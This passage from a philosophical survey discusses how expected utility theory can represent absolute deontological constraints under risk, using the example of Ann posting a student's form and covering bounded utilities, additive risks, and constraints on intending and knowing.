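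Smith has defended this approach against Björn Lundgren and Stefánsson in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Other critics object that risks add up. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, replies that a different interpretation of the theory can partly avoid this objection, but the objection remains serious when there are many risks. If Ann posts a hundred forms for a hundred students, and each has a 4% chance of going missing, the chance that all of them arrive is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. Even if losing any particular form would be abnormal, she can be almost certain that somebody will lose the chance to choose.

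### Limiting the value of everything else

Lazar and Lee-Stronach showed in 2019 that finite utilities can represent an absolute constraint, at least when the agent is certain that an act would break it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the method is to limit the total value of everything else and make breaking the constraint worse than that limit.

Suppose that Ann assigns a value of 10k/(k + 1) to protecting k of the neighbours' children from interference, and a value of −100 to interfering with Ben. Protecting one child is then worth 5, protecting nine is worth 9, and protecting any number is worth less than 10. Ann therefore never knowingly interferes with Ben, however many children it would protect. She will accept a 4% risk of interfering with him to protect one child, because that risk has an expected value of −4, but she will never accept a risk of 10% or more.

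Ann satisfies all four axioms, including continuity. Her utility function also explains why she treats risk and certainty differently, which Cote thought an absolutist could not explain. She assigns interference the same disutility in both cases and multiplies it by the probability that interference occurs.

The limit is hard to defend. Protecting 99 children is worth 9.9, so Ann would rather protect 99 for certain than have a 99% chance of protecting a billion. According to the encyclopedia, it is unclear why saving one person should count for less because we have already saved others. The limit is more plausible when Ann's other aims are private, such as having a doctor in the family or a free afternoon, since few people think these could be worth an unlimited amount.

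Lazar also thinks that expected utility theory needs substantial changes before it can account for deontology. For example, it has to allow people not to do what would be best when doing it would be too great a sacrifice for them.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Sven Ove Hansson doubt that expected utility theory suits deontology at all. One reason for doubt is that the value of an outcome is not supposed to depend on how likely it was. Suppose Ann gives the form to a courier who loses half of his deliveries, and the form happens to arrive. Ben gets to choose, just as if Ann had delivered it herself, but many people would say that, by taking the risk, she failed to respect him.

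Ann can answer this by including her own estimate of the risk in the outcome, since what she believed when she acted is a fact about the world. She can then subtract 100 from any history in which she took a risk above 5%. Because she knows what risk she is taking, she can be certain when it exceeds 5%, and a finite utility function can represent her limit. The coin toss no longer violates independence, because using the courier after a toss leads to a different outcome from using him without one. But she still has to decide whether to add up the risks to Ben and his sister, and her outcomes now have to include probabilities.

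### Intending and knowing

Many constraints depend on the agent's state of mind, and these may avoid some of the difficulties. If the constraint only forbids Ann from *intending* to interfere, she may use the post, because she doesn't want the letter to go missing. Almost every act carries some risk of interfering with someone, but very few involve an intention to do so, so her other values can guide most of her decisions even if the constraint is absolute.

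The failure of continuity also matters less. If Ann always knows what she intends, each option either certainly breaks the constraint or certainly satisfies it. Suppose her other values add up to between 0 and 10 for any act, and she subtracts 11 for intending to interfere. Then every act that breaks the constraint has a utility below zero, and every act that satisfies it has a utility of at least zero. No choice she actually faces would reveal how much weight she gives respect relative to her other values, although the axioms still require her to rank imaginary lotteries that would reveal it.

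But people don't always know their own motives. Ann may tell Ben how few music graduates find work and be unsure whether she is informing him or steering him. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that she is steering him, she has to decide whether that is too high, and she faces the earlier problems again.

A constraint on intentions also permits too much. Ann could save money by using a courier who loses nine forms in ten, and she would not be intending to interfere with anyone. She needs another principle to determine how careful she should be, and it will have to deal with risk.

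Perhaps she must avoid *knowingly* interfering. This rules out imposing medicine even as a side effect of saving money, and it permits her to post a form that will probably arrive. But it is unclear how sure she must be to count as knowing. The constraint almost never applies if she must be certain, and it is another limit on risk if 95% is enough. The hundred forms are an awkward case because she can be about 98% sure that she will interfere with somebody, although the chance for each student is only 4%.

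A much stricter rule forbids Ann to act unless she knows that she will not interfere. Nozick considered principles like this for punishment. In the strongest version, if an act would violate someone's rights unless some condition holds, nobody may perform it without knowing that the condition holds. In a weaker version, it is enough to have established that the condition holds from the best possible position for finding out. Cote thinks that if we ignore only absurd possibilities, even the weaker version amounts to taking the safe option whenever there is one.

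He draws the same conclusion from Tenenbaum's interpretation of Kant. On this interpretation, duties apply to what we can will directly, and we can will directly only what we know we can do by willing it. If Ann knows that delivering the form ensures that she interferes with nobody, she can will not to interfere by willing to deliver it. She can't do this by willing to post it, because she doesn't know that it will arrive. So if her duty not to interfere is absolute, she has to deliver the form.

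This argument depends on Ann knowing that she won't hit a cyclist. If she can know that despite a small chance of an accident, she might also know that a registered letter will arrive, and then she is permitted to post it. If she can't, she has no option that she knows is safe, and the argument doesn't require her to choose either one.
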